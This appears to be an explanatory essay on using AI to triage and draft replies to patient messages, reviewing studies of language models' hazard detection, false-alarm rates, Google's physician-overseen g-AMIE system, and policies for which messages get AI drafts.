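The best recent test is *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which used 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. Three physicians read each message and found a hazard, such as worsening drug use or a problem in pregnancy, in 165 of them (8.2%). Three language models, told to err toward escalation, then judged the same messages. The researchers also tested simpler software, including a word-based classifier that they could set to flag more messages and miss fewer hazards.

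| System | Hazards caught (sensitivity) | Alerts per 1,000 messages | Alerts that were real | Hazards missed per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 143 | 17% | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 153 | 17% | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 7 | 23% | 81 |
| Word-based classifier, set to miss few | 86% | 729 | 10% | 12 |

Basu and colleagues consider the word-based classifier usable as a first screen if clinicians review everything it flags. That seems generous, because it flagged 73% of the messages, and flagging that many at random would have caught about 73% of the hazards. A nurse who has to read 729 of every 1,000 messages might as well read the other 271, since they contain the 12 hazards the classifier missed.

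The language models did much better on 41 messages that physicians made up. Claude caught 22 of the 27 hazards and GPT-5.5 caught 23. When the researchers gave the models similar labeled messages as examples, both caught all 27. On the real messages, the same examples made both models worse, perhaps partly because real patients used more slang and wrote more simply. A hospital shouldn't buy an urgency detector based on its results on invented messages. The 81% accuracy in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) is even weaker evidence, because a small language model wrote both the messages and the urgency labels.

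The Medicaid results may not apply everywhere. These patients averaged four emergency visits a year, each model received one message at a time, and "hazard" covered more than emergencies. Systems may do better with plainly life-threatening symptoms. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* reports that one system for surgical patients handled 12 of 14 correctly. The system missed a hot, swollen, painful leg, which can mean a blood clot, and a sudden loss of feeling in an arm. None of these studies tested messages to lawyers.

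Gatto and colleagues use models that compare two messages at a time and choose the more urgent, then sort the inbox by how often each message is chosen. This avoids defining "urgent", a word clinicians define in different ways. An inbox of 30 messages takes 435 comparisons. Training small models for the task improved their sorting scores by 15 to 16 points.

Sorting messages by urgency is useful for a nurse who will read them all anyway. But some message always ranks first, even on a quiet day, so the ranking can't determine when to wake a doctor. Most of the urgency labels also came from what clinicians had told the patients. If a doctor missed an emergency, its label would be less urgent than it should have been.

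### Why most alarms are false

Emergencies are much rarer than the hazards in the Medicaid study. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 messages a month, and a detector catches 90% of the urgent ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Its alerts look very different depending on how many messages are urgent:

| | 20 urgent messages | 820 urgent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages caught | 18 | 738 |
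| Urgent messages missed | 2 | 82 |
| False alarms | 499 | 459 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 3.5% | 62% |

The detector catches 90% of emergencies and wrongly flags 5% of other messages in both columns. When only 20 of 10,000 messages are emergencies, it flags 18 of them along with about 499 other messages, so about 28 of every 29 alerts are false. Overall accuracy hides this problem, because software that never flagged anything would classify 99.8% of the messages correctly and miss all 20 emergencies.

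A clinic could still find this detector useful. If a nurse needs a minute to check each alert, the 517 alerts take less than nine hours a month, or about 29 minutes for each emergency found. The Southern California group deliberately accepted more false alarms for serious symptoms. But after 28 false alarms, a nurse may barely read the next alert.

The same error rate would be unacceptable if every alert sent the patient to the emergency room, since 499 people would make a needless and possibly expensive trip. So the software should alert a nurse on weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence to send a patient there. When the evidence is weaker, the message can use a conditional instruction, such as "If your lips or tongue are swelling, call 911 now," because the patient can check for swelling immediately and the software can't.

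### Gathering facts and withholding advice

An assistant could also use the wait to ask questions. Google's g-AMIE, described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, interviews patients by text but is designed not to give them individual diagnoses or treatment advice. A separate AI agent checks each reply and rewrites any that contains such advice. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message. A primary care physician can edit and authorize the message, or arrange a follow-up consultation instead.

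The researchers tested this in 2025 with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Two groups of clinicians did the same interviews under the same ban on advice. One group was 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. The overseeing physicians, who didn't know who or what had done each interview, accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits, compared with 93.3% of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 80% of those from the early-career physicians.

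Acceptance doesn't mean the messages were right, since independent evaluators concluded that the overseeing physician had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. g-AMIE's interviews were more impressive, covering 64% of the warning signs listed for each scenario, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians.

These comparisons don't show that g-AMIE would beat clinicians in ordinary practice. The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and doctors usually give advice as they go. The patients were actors, and Google's parent company paid for the study. The overseeing physicians said the system gave them too few ways to escalate care or contact the patient directly, which is a serious gap for urgent cases.

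A clinic that copied the design would need an exception to the ban, because "call an ambulance" is individual advice too. It would also need someone to watch for the answers. With Mo, a chat assistant from the company Alan, a doctor must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. This is much safer than leaving an inbox unread over the weekend, but it requires a doctor on duty.

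### Which messages should get a draft

A hospital can have the software draft a reply to every message, or only to those in safe categories such as refills, appointments and forms. One argument for drafting every reply is that drafts help most with longer answers, such as those about side effects or recovery, while messages in the safe categories mostly need only a line or two.

But drafting a reply to every message creates drafts for the many messages that get no reply. It also puts a finished answer beside every message about an emergency, even though drafts like GPT-4's in Boston can fail to tell the patient to come in.

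Restricting AI drafts to safe categories, such as refill requests, doesn't exclude every urgent message. A patient who writes, "Can I get another inhaler? I've used mine ten times since last night," is asking for a refill but may need an ambulance. Software that sorts only by topic could draft a routine reply saying the inhaler will be ready on Thursday.

The better policy is to check every message for triggers first, then draft replies to administrative requests and routine clinical questions that have none. Many messages should go to someone other than the doctor. Kaiser Permanente's *Algorithm can label messages to physicians to streamline review process* reports that AI labels helped regional staff in Northern California handle messages before they reached a doctor's inbox. The staff, who included medical assistants, pharmacists and other doctors, resolved 31.9% of more than 4.7 million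 messages, according to Fierce Healthcare.

This policy has two risks. Clinicians may treat a draft as a sign that the message is safe, although the detector in the example misses two emergencies in 20. Doctors may also answer the messages that have drafts first. So when the software doesn't draft a reply, it has to move the message up the queue, show the reason ("no draft: possible swelling of the lips") and alert a named person. If that person doesn't open the message within a few minutes, the alert should go to someone else. Without these steps, the woman with the swollen lips might be better off with a mediocre draft, because somebody would have opened her message.
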